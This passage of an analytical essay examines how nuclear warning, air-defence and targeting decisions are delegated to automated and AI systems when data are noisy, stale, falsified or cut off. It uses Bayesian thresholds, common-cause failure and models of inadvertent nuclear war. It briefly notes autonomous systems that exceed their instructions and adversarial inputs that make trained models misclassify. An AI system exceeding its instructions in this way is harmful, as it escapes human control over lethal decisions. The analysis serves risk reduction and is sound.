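# Delegating Consequential Decisions to Automated and AI-Assisted Systems When Information Is Degraded

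## What is delegated, and how information degrades

Delegation means giving another person, or a machine, the right or the practical power to make a decision that one could have kept. Governments, armed forces and airlines delegate because someone or something else is closer to events, faster or better informed. Delegation is dangerous when the decision is grave and the information behind it is unreliable. In the most extreme case, a warning system reports a nuclear attack, and leaders have only minutes to decide how to respond without being sure that the report is true. Air defence crews, airline pilots and, more recently, officers who use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets have faced smaller versions of this problem, and most of the observed failures come from these smaller cases.

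Making and carrying out such a decision takes five steps. A sensor, such as a radar or an infrared satellite, picks up a signal. Classification turns the signal into a claim about the world, such as "this is a missile, and it is heading here." A recommendation sets out how to respond. The last two steps are the decision and its execution.

People can delegate each link to a machine without delegating the others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) based a design method on this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, and argued that designers can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In US missile warning, the level of automation varies by stage. Existing systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically,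 while human operators interpret the results, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. That software would automate part of the classification link without changing who makes the decision.

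### Four grades of delegation

At any link, a person may also delegate more or less. At the lowest level, the machine supplies information and a person does the rest. At the next, it recommends, and nothing happens until someone approves. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at the highest it acts alone. Roboticist Noel Sharkey set out a similar scale in a 2018 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), but with five levels, because he split the "recommends" level in two. The split matters because an officer has to compare targets when a program lists several, but only has to say yes when it picks one and waits for approval.

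| Grade | What the person still does | ICRAC level | Nearest US military term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine informs | Deliberates and decides | 1 | none |
| Machine recommends | Chooses from a list, or approves one proposal | 2 and 3 | semi-autonomous |
| Machine acts unless vetoed | Watches, and may stop it in time | 4 | operator-supervised autonomous |
| Machine acts alone | Switches it on | 5 | autonomous |

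The US terms come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) and are only a rough match. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human "in the loop", though officials and commentators often say it does. The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", without specifying the grade. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Stating which link is delegated, and to what grade, avoids most of that disagreement.

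### Why a signature may not carry authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model on this distinction. In the five-link chain, the officer can easily have formal authority without real authority. Let *x* be what the machine displays and *y* what the officer knows from other sources, so that the officer's decision is *d* = *g*(*x*, *y*). If *y* is empty, *d* depends on *x* alone, and whatever produced *x* has determined the decision even though the officer still signs it.

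Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) make the same point from computer security in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* They treat proposal, approval, command and execution as separate powers and ask which group of parties could bring about the action without needing a decision from anyone outside it. They argue that a second party adds no real check if the first can rewrite its rule, switch it off, go around it or manufacture every input it accepts. An officer ordered to approve when two displays agree is in that last position if both displays run on one data feed. Wu, Wang and Zhang work for a security company and offer a method of analysis, but they don't measure how often this happens.

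In practice *y* is seldom completely empty. Agahi notes that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context that shows whether the launch is a threat. An officer who knows that the week has been quiet has evidence that radar cannot supply. This is the best argument for keeping a person at the decision link, but that person's outside knowledge may not be independent of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI projects, warned that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems may shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing it. The officer's outside knowledge may then come from the same kind of source as the display. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he judged that the gravest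 nuclear risks from AI may come from these systems, rather than from giving machines launch authority. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball raises a concern about the recommendation link, where commanders under pressure may receive a ready-made menu of responses and never think of an option outside it.

Civilian regulation has a stricter idea of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) counts a person as overseeing an automated system only if that person monitors it, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Evaluation requires some *y*, and a signature alone does not count as oversight.

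### Accident and unauthorised use

Delegation can lead to two kinds of harm, accidents and unauthorised use. An accident is harm from a malfunction, or from a properly authorised decision based on wrong information. Unauthorised use is action by a person or system that has no valid authority or acts under forged authority. If an enemy feeds a commander false information and the commander fires because of it, the result is an accident, because the commander had the authority to fire. If the enemy forges the commander's order, the result is unauthorised use. Better sensors help against false information but not against forged orders, which require codes and locks.

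This distinction can be unclear for machines. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says an autonomous system may malfunction, exceed its instructions, or fall under someone else's control. A program that exceeds its instructions because of a coding error fits both definitions. Sisson worries that the country affected might struggle to tell any of these from a deliberate attack.

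Nuclear weapons must always work when someone with valid authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Nuclear planners call this the always/never requirement, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, writes that American leaders wanted forces able to strike at any hour of any day, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States, but also wanted no serious accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorised use. Strategists call the measures that serve "always" positive control and those that serve "never" negative control.

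The requirement does not prevent a launch based on a false warning. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, the weapons should never launch "if no legal order has been given". If a president believes a false warning and gives a legal order, the launch meets both halves of the requirement. It would be an accident even though codes, locks and two-person rules had all worked as designed.

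Reducing one of the two risks can increase the other. For example, a government that fears losing its capital in the first minutes of a war might give its submarine captains the codes and standing permission to retaliate if the capital is destroyed. The president can then wait out a doubtful warning without losing the country's ability to strike back. This lowers the risk of an accident at the top but raises the risk of unauthorised use, since a dozen captains can now fire where only the president could before. Taking the codes back reverses both effects. Replacing the captains with machines would remove the danger of a rogue captain, but also the one person aboard who might question whether a dead radio really means the capital has been destroyed. Governments change how much they delegate over time, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes that some states may change their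 arrangements as a crisis unfolds. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate to lower commanders early in a crisis, which suggests that the delegation that lets a president wait can also do serious harm.

### How information degrades

Different types of degraded information call for different remedies. Noise is error scattered around the truth, as when a radar returns echoes from objects that are not missiles. Adding sensors helps if their errors are independent. Data may also be missing because a satellite has failed or never covered the area. Software that fills gaps with its best estimate can hide missing data that a person might have noticed.

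Stale data were once correct, so they look clean and raise no alarm, and a second source doesn't help if it draws on the same old file. Agahi cites the February 28, 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as an example of the danger of trusting AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to *Newsweek*'s "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), press reports cite US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

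Falsified data differ from all of these because an adversary chooses the errors, and will choose the ones that do the most damage. Shanahan's examples include fabricated audio or video of a leader's statements in a crisis, and disinformation that manipulates the indicators used for strategic warning. The last type is lost communications, where good data may exist but do not arrive, and neither do orders, corrections or a recall. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summary of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons reproduces a list of causes that includes human error, malfunction, degraded communications, coding errors and cyber attack. Any of these can produce more than one type of degradation at once.

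Whether authority should move depends on whether the machine, the human in charge, or both have lost the information. Knowing the type of degradation is not enough to determine who should decide.

If the machine's sensors fail while the officer can still telephone another radar station, authority should go to the officer. Engineers call it deferral when a system hands a case back to a human, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires something similar. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intentions must break off or obtain further input from an operator. If jamming cuts off headquarters while the weapon still has good sensors, the argument favours giving authority to the weapon. This is the strongest case for predelegation, which means authorising subordinates or a machine in advance to act if stated conditions hold. The Carnegie Endowment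 says leaders would much prefer to avoid predelegation, because it means authorising military action without knowing exactly when or how the authority will be used.

Rules sometimes forbid delegating a decision to a machine even when the machine has good information. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact with their operators could not select and engage targets that an authorised human had not already selected. Even a drone with excellent sensors would have to let a new target go. The department in effect accepted that more targets would escape in exchange for fewer attacks that no person had chosen.

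If the machine and the officer have both lost the information, transferring authority between them doesn't help, and the remaining choice is between waiting and acting without it. This situation arises more often than the number of screens and sensors suggests, because one faulty feed may supply both the machine's classification and the officer's display. The failure of several safeguards through a shared fault is called common-cause failure.

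The people involved may not know which situation they are in. A faulty sensor can keep sending readings that look normal, and a headquarters that has been cut off cannot tell whether the remote post still has good data. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and suggests that AI could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to a malfunction. This would help, but only if the fault leaves a pattern that software can find, and an adversary who falsifies data will try not to leave one.

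### Nuclear command and control, and launch on warning

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. The sensors, communications, procedures and staff that make it possible are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list its five functions as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. By some estimates the American version comprises more than 200 systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies and keep their command hubs near the political centre, which raises the danger that a single failure disables the whole system. In the American system, warnings go into decision support, whose output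 goes into the targeting databases, so a classification error can travel the length of the chain. How far AI has entered NC3 is disputed. Saltini and colleagues inferred from official statements and from laboratories' contracts with AI companies that integration was very probably already under way. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, but thought its indirect entry through neighbouring ones "all but certain".

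Launch on warning is a policy of retaliating once an attack is detected, before it lands. Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, explains that stable deterrence requires that no country be able to disarm another with a surprise first strike, so the United States built the ability to respond while under attack, before it loses most of its forces, its command system and even its president. This leaves little time to decide. Shanahan puts the interval at "mere minutes", against days or weeks in slower crises, and Winnefeld argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer. *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relays a *New York Times* investigation into more than a hundred Chinese studies, whose writers fear that American AI will shrink China's time to decide from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds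 or less, and push Beijing towards launch on warning itself. Under such a policy, the information has little chance to improve before the deadline, because the decision must be made before the arrival of the warheads could confirm the attack.

No state has ever launched a nuclear weapon on a false warning, so nobody can compare systems by counting the false-warning launches they produced. The clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Missile-warning radars have run for about 65 years. If the chance of a launch on a false warning were a constant 4.5 per cent a year, 65 years without one would still occur about one time in twenty (0.955^65 is roughly 0.05). Simulation cannot make up for the missing data either. Shanahan holds that no current model captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are crucial but insufficient.

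Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Archives show who had authority to launch, but seldom what those people would have done with it. Past false alarms involved real crews and real warnings, but none ended in a launch. The fatal cases come from air defence and aviation, where the stakes are lower and the systems simpler. Laboratory experiments can vary a machine's reliability while holding everything else constant, but the volunteers have little to lose. War-game players face a plausible crisis but know that it is a game. An AI model can be given the same falsified warning a thousand times, but this does not show how a president would interpret its answer. Because these kinds of study have different weaknesses, a finding that appears in several of them deserves more trust than a strong result in one.

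## Decision theory: when a warning justifies acting

Someone who receives a warning can err by acting when no threat exists (a Type I error) or by failing to act when one does (a Type II error). How sure they must be before acting depends on how bad each error would be, and decision theory expresses this relationship as a formula.

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, given everything known so far. Let *F* be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse it is to act than to hold when there is no threat. Let *M* be the cost of failing to act, meaning how much worse it is to hold than to act when the threat is real. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better only if

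*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds that the threat is real. If acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real threat, the person should act when the probability of a real threat is above 50%. If acting on a false alarm is a hundred times worse, the odds must exceed 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

For a nuclear launch, people disagree about *F*/*M*. Launching on a false warning starts a nuclear war. A country that doesn't launch before real warheads land may lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders, but its submarines could still retaliate, and launching earlier would save few of the people under the warheads. If so, *F*/*M* is far above 1. Supporters of launch on warning reply that a country that might lose its power to retaliate invites attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives a similar argument for automated retaliation systems, which could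 strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. The formula omits this benefit because it takes the chance of attack as given. A government setting policy in peacetime can reasonably count the benefit, but an officer responding to an alarm can't, because by then deterrence has already worked or failed.

### What an alarm is worth

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of such an alarm during an attack divided by its probability when there is no attack.

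In a hypothetical example with figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple, a warning system makes 10,000 assessments a year, about one every 53 minutes. The chance of an attack is one in a million in each period, or about 1% over a year. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.001 = 990, so one alarm raises the odds of an attack from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Over a century, a sensor would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true alarm.

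Adding a second sensor of a different kind makes a warning much stronger evidence if its errors are independent of the first's. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs missile warning for the United States and Canada, looks for agreement between satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile in flight, a practice known as dual phenomenology. If each of two independent alarms multiplies the odds of attack by 990, together they multiply them by about 980,000, which brings the chance of attack to about 50%. If acting wrongly is a hundred times worse than failing to act, the right decision is still to hold, even though both sensors agree.

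The starting odds of an attack matter as much as the sensors. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand per period. One alarm then implies about a 9% chance of attack, and two independent alarms about 99%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote the nuclear-command analyst Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards attack, so a single false sensor alarm could be enough for that assessment. With the figures above, the "high-confidence" warning would be false about 91% of the time. Intelligence belongs in the starting odds, and counting it as another sensor gives it too much weight.

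### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains where detection and false-alarm rates come from. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) traces it to Peterson, Birdsall and others in the 1950s, who balanced the costs of true and false detections of a signal buried in noise. Suppose a sensor scores how much a scene resembles a missile launch. Scores scatter around a low average when nothing is happening and around a high average during an attack, and the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations of the scatter. The threshold is the score above which the alarm sounds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and reducing both requires better sensitivity.

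If the scatter follows a bell curve, the sensor in the example has a sensitivity of about 5.4 and a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the quiet average. If noise doubles the scatter and the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 6%, and detection falls from 99% to about 88%. An operator could double the threshold to restore the old false-alarm rate, but the sensor would then detect only about 35% of attacks. No threshold restores both rates, because the noise has destroyed information.

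A drifting instrument is easier to repair. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the two averages stay as far apart as before, but the false-alarm rate climbs to about 1.8%, as if someone had lowered the threshold by the same amount. Recalibration fixes this completely if someone notices the drift.

Missing data carry information too, if an attack makes them more or less likely. Blum and Paté-Cornell show this with Pearl Harbor. American listeners last picked up radio signals they attributed to the Japanese carrier force on November 26, 1941, and heard nothing more before the attack on December 7. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported no sign that the fleet had moved. Yet a US study that March had warned that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence. Silence was therefore more probable if the carriers were sailing for Hawaii than if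 they were in the islands where American analysts expected heavy radio traffic, so by Bayes' rule the analysts should have raised the odds that the carriers were heading for Hawaii.

According to Blair, NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as evidence of attack, because saboteurs or jammers might have caused it. This inference is sound only if outages are much more common before an attack than in a crisis that ends peacefully. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point out that some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy fighting a conventional war might strike one without knowing its nuclear role. The more often that happens, the weaker an outage is as evidence of a nuclear attack.

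When data may be falsified, the denominator of the likelihood ratio must also include the chance that someone is faking the alarm. That chance is probably highest in a crisis, and testing the sensor cannot reveal it.

### When sensors fail together

All the benefit of a second sensor came from multiplying two small probabilities, and that step is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose that one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that triggers both, such as a software fault in the computer that processes the two feeds. In a quiet period the chance of a double false alarm is now

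0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or one in ten thousand, instead of one in a million. Two alarms now mean about a 1% chance of attack. If a machine fires whenever both sensors alarm, it will fire falsely about once a year, where the designers expected once a century.

| Condition of the two sensors | Chance of attack after two alarms | False firings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and independent | about 50% | 0.01 |
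| A tenth of false alarms share a cause | about 1% | 1 |
| Each false-alarm rate up tenfold, still independent | about 1% | 1 |
| Scatter doubled in both, still independent | about 0.02% | 37 |

Adding sensors doesn't remove a fault they all share. If every added sensor is exposed to it, the chance that they all give a false alarm together never drops below one in ten thousand, so the probability of attack never gets much above 1%, however many sensors give an alarm. For that probability to reach one in three after two alarms, the shared cause must account for no more than one false alarm in a thousand. Reactor-safety engineers have long had methods for this problem, and *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) extends them to systems whose state changes over time, using a "shock" that can disable several components at once. Blum and Paté-Cornell take the simpler precaution of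 treating dependent sources as a single source.

The best argument for AI in early warning is that it might reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, raising sensitivity, as *Out of the Loop Again* notes. Suppose it cut each sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%. With independent errors, a double false alarm would happen once in 10,000 years. But if one AI model classified both feeds and caused every false alarm, the sensors would always err together, and a double false alarm would happen once a year. The improved system would produce fewer double false alarms than the original pair of independent sensors only if fewer than about one in a hundred of its false alarms shared a cause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this danger in China, where interest in fusing data from different types of sensor,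 and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, could undermine the independent cross-check. FAS (2025) reports a broad understanding at an expert workshop that AI is already part of some early-warning and signal-processing systems.

### What a fixed rule does when its sensors decline

A threshold is right only for a particular sensor sensitivity, chance of attack and judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. Delegating the decision to an automated rule fixes all three assumptions when the rule is written. "Fire if both sensors alarm" might be defensible when two alarms mean a 50% chance of attack. If the sensors degrade until two alarms mean a 1% chance, the machine will still apply the rule unless it can detect the decline.

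How easily the machine could detect the degradation depends on the fault. If each sensor's false-alarm rate rises tenfold, from ten a year to a hundred, a simple log would reveal the change within a month. The machine could then require more evidence (three alarms would now be as strong evidence as two were before) or hand the decision back to a person. A shared cause does just as much damage, but the log would not reveal it because each sensor still raises ten false alarms a year. The first visible symptom is a double alarm, which is also what triggers the rule. Engineers therefore have to look for the shared cause beforehand, by tracing which components the two feeds have in common or by checking whether their weak readings, far below the alarm threshold, rise and fall together.

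Having an officer make the decision doesn't change this calculation unless the officer has evidence from outside the two feeds or good reason to doubt them. An AI system that gives a probability instead of only an alarm would help if its probabilities stayed accurate on the degraded data, which would need to be tested.

### The value of waiting

The rule so far offers two options, but usually there is a third, which is to wait for more evidence. Suppose that a second sensor will report shortly. It confirms a real attack with probability *h* and wrongly confirms a false one with probability *f*. Let *D* be the cost of acting late on a real attack. Acting at once is better than waiting only if

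*p* / (1 − *p*) > (1 − *f*)*F* / (*hD* + (1 − *h*)*M*)

If *h* is 99%, *f* is 0.1%, and a late response is a tenth as bad as none, the odds needed to justify acting immediately are about nine times *F*/*M*. A commander who considers the two mistakes equally bad would act at a probability of 50% if waiting were impossible, but should otherwise act immediately only above 90%. If a late response is as bad as none, so that *D* equals *M*, waiting has no value.

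Delay is worse than error only when the means of responding will be gone, the confirming sensor is poor, or no more information is coming. Shared faults also weaken the case for waiting. If a tenth of false alarms appear on both sensors, waiting for the second sensor filters out 90% of false alarms, instead of the 99.9% it would filter out without shared faults.

The time available to decide depends mostly on where the missiles come from. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimates that if missiles were launched from the Soviet Union, a US president who waited for a second type of sensor would have 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide. If they came from a submarine near the coast, the president would have at most 2.5 minutes and possibly none. These figures allow three minutes to carry out a launch order, though Marsh thought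 six minutes more realistic. Borning (1987) observed that such short warning times make computers indispensable, so the situations that leave the least time for checking also depend most on machines.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability that a false alarm would still be unresolved when the time to decide runs out. They assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a false alarm remains unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average resolution time. Their most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. With their most likely decision times for a crisis, a false alarm of a land-based missile attack on the United States would still be unresolved at the deadline about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 40% for a submarine missile attack. For submarine missiles aimed at Russia, decision time is effectively zero, so almost every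 false alarm would be unresolved at the deadline.

Waiting also produces evidence. Marsh notes that if the computers predict impact in ten minutes and the officers are still conferring after fifteen, there was probably no launch. A government can wait for that evidence only if it could survive a first strike and still respond. This is the reasoning behind Winnefeld's option to delay, and it means spending on survivable submarines and command posts also gives leaders more time to question a warning.

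Blum and Paté-Cornell model the choice between acting and waiting. After each new signal, the analyst updates the probability of every stage of a crisis, projects these probabilities forward, and compares the expected loss from an alert now with the expected loss from an alert at each later time. If a later alert has the lowest expected loss, the analyst waits for the next signal and calculates again. The model assumes that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never wholly false. Because every serious alarm in nuclear warning so far has been wholly false, the model is unsuitable for that use as it stands.

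### Models of launch on a false warning

Since the 1980s, a few researchers have tried to quantify the risk of launching in response to a false alarm. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, ranging from launch on impact through launch on attack assessment and launch under attack to launch on warning. For each, they proposed a way to compute the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond, either because the warning and command system had failed or because an attack had destroyed part of the forces. They included the steps that authorise a launch and what they described as a very crude analysis of how many forces would survive. A government using their method must state how much extra risk of accident it accepts for a given gain in readiness.

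Marsh estimated how soon two of these policies could lead to an accidental war, meaning one started by a launch on a false alarm. Her data came from NORAD, where officers handle a possible attack in up to three conferences. A missile display conference examines a suspicious signal, a threat assessment conference follows if the threat looks serious, and a missile attack conference brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983 NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year on possible threats, but only six threat assessment conferences in total, two a year from 1978 to 1980. Marsh took this as about one serious false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, which she defined as acting on one type of sensor, an accidental war could come after as little as one year if the president retaliated each time. Under launch under attack, which requires both types of sensor, two separate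 false alarms must overlap for long enough to carry out a launch, and she put the expected wait at 19,467 years or more.

That reassuring figure assumes that false alarms in the two types of sensor are independent. If one in ten of her yearly false alarms struck both types, the expected wait would be ten years. The six incidents behind her rate suggest that shared faults are a real possibility. In each one, the sensor site's own display showed no launch, which points to a fault in the computers that combine the separate feeds. Marsh also argued that NORAD had since changed its procedures so that a similar fault would probably stop at an earlier stage, and her calculation does not include this improvement.

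Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated a far higher risk from NORAD's false-alarm data. They modelled the sequence from alarm to launch and found almost no time to decide unless a country adopted launch on warning, which they thought both superpowers would feel forced to do in a serious crisis. Under that policy, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had already objected that earlier work by Sennott and Crissey counted every missile display conference as a false alarm, which multiplies the rate by a hundred or more. She also attributed the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and looser criteria for holding one. The choice of definition probably explains much of the difference between their result and the estimate of 19,467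 years. Her definition suits peacetime, but theirs is easier to defend in a crisis, when officers might treat an unexplained signal as an attack.

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often crises occur, which Wallace and colleagues had not done. They call a launch on a false alarm "inadvertent" and keep "accidental" for failures of the safeguards on the weapons. They use a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In their model, false alarms occur at random at some average rate, and one leads to war only if a series of conditions is met, such as promotion to a missile attack conference and a leader's decision to launch. To get the rate of inadvertent war, they multiply the rate of each kind of false alarm by the probability of each condition, then add the results.

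The model's inputs were NORAD's counts from 1977 to 1983 and a most likely rate of one US–Russian crisis in 50 years, lasting between 13 and 30 days. Each of 10,000 runs drew its inputs from ranges instead of using single values. The average chance of inadvertent war was 2% per year and the median was 0.9%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. Assuming no launch could happen in calm periods halved the average to 1%.

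That result depends almost entirely on the probability that a leader who faces a convincing false alarm will launch, and there is almost no evidence about that probability. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues had no cases to draw on and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages 50%. For calm periods they had one case, the 1995 Russian alert over a Norwegian research rocket, and assumed an average of one in three. If the true chance in a crisis were 1%, the crisis half of the average would shrink about fiftyfold. Barrett and colleagues warn readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends.

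The trends are more informative than the totals because the doubtful probability of launch appears in both figures in each comparison and largely cancels out. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one did so, it would fall to 0.5%. Taking both countries' forces off alert half of the time would cut the risk roughly in half.

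Other estimates are similar. Martin Hellman of Stanford puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) combined crises, false alarms and escalating conventional wars, and found an expected probability of nuclear war of more than 50% for the previous 66 years, which matches a steady risk of about 1% a year. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, their decision times from Wallace and colleagues, and their alarm counts from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues. An error in any of these would also affect their estimate.

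Since 2024, modellers have mostly worked on related questions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how smaller wars could draw in great powers. In one pathway, autonomous weapons misidentify targets and AI-made disinformation hampers crisis communication. The paper rates this pathway "somewhat likely" to raise the probability of great-power conflict, though better early warning could offset the effect. It does not model a launch on a false warning. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so anyone updating the older models to include AI components would have to start from data about 40 years old.

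### A ceiling of one launch in ten million years

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to use this kind of modelling as a standard. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop does not show how likely an accident is. They propose that nuclear states agree on a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and leave each state free to decide how to meet it. Their precedent is civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission illustrates the approach with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it.

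States would check whether they meet the limit using event trees, which trace what could follow from a fault. Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI system that "hallucinates" a threat, producing data about something that isn't there. On one branch, backup systems correct the error automatically. On another, operators check the source data and catch it. If both fail, someone formulates strike recommendations based on the false threat. Multiplying the probabilities along that path gives the risk from the starting fault. If the sum over all starting faults exceeds the limit, the state must remove the risky AI component or strengthen the checks.

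Multiplying the failure rates of several checks gives the right risk only if the checks fail independently. Suppose hallucinated threats occur ten times a year and each check fails 1% of the time. Four independent checks would bring the risk down to the limit of one in ten million a year. But if 1% of each check's failures came from a cause that defeats all of them, such as a corrupted database, the risk would be one in a thousand a year, 10,000 times over the limit. Adding checks that the same cause defeats would not lower it. To comply, the state would have to show that no more than about one failure in a million had a shared cause, and nobody has data precise enough to show that.

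Testing can't establish that the accident rate is low enough, because ruling out a rate above one in ten million years with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without an accident. Engineers can test software on hundreds of millions of simulated warnings, but they can't do the same with the officers who check it, and the simulations contain only faults that someone has thought of. AI adds faults with no fixed probability, because they depend on what an enemy chooses to do. Avin and Amadae describe "adversarial examples", inputs that an attacker designs so that a trained model reliably makes the wrong decision, and wrote in 2019 that nobody had found a robust defence. They also conclude that nobody can guarantee the security of the nuclear command system as a whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes research on catastrophic AI risks as working under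 deep uncertainty and with few precedents, a poor basis for estimating probabilities as small as one in ten million.

Even careful modellers leave things out. If there is one chance in a thousand that the tree omits a path with a 1% annual risk, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the limit.

Saltini and Pan accept that these methods struggle with human error, organisations and safety culture, and that reactor regulators therefore still require layers of backup. They also accept that confident estimates may prove impossible, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. That defence is fair, but it supports using an event tree only to reject designs that break the limit even on generous assumptions. An event tree can't show that a design is safe enough, because the calculation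 leaves out shared and unforeseen faults. Existing arrangements might not meet the limit either. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate, which assumes no AI in the system, is about 90,000 times the proposed limit, and even the low end of their range is 2,000 times too high.

Saltini and Pan's other standard, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is less demanding. A state would have to compare the same system with and without the AI component, and many of the unknown quantities would be common to both versions. The state would still need to estimate how many failures the new component shares with the old ones, but an error in that estimate would do harm only if it reversed the ranking.

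## Delegation theory: when to let a better-informed agent decide

A threshold for acting applies to whoever makes the decision, but it doesn't determine who that should be. Economists and political scientists study that question with models of a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal and agent might be a president and a submarine captain, or an air defence officer and a program that picks targets. By delegating, the principal can use the agent's knowledge but gives up some control over what the agent does with it.

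### The standard model

Most of this work builds on a model that Bengt Holmström published in 1984. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates it in a simple form. The situation, called the state, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It can represent how strong a response is needed, from none to the strongest available. The principal wants the action to match the state. The agent sees the state and wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount *b*, the preference gap. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual action and the one it wanted, and the principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently.

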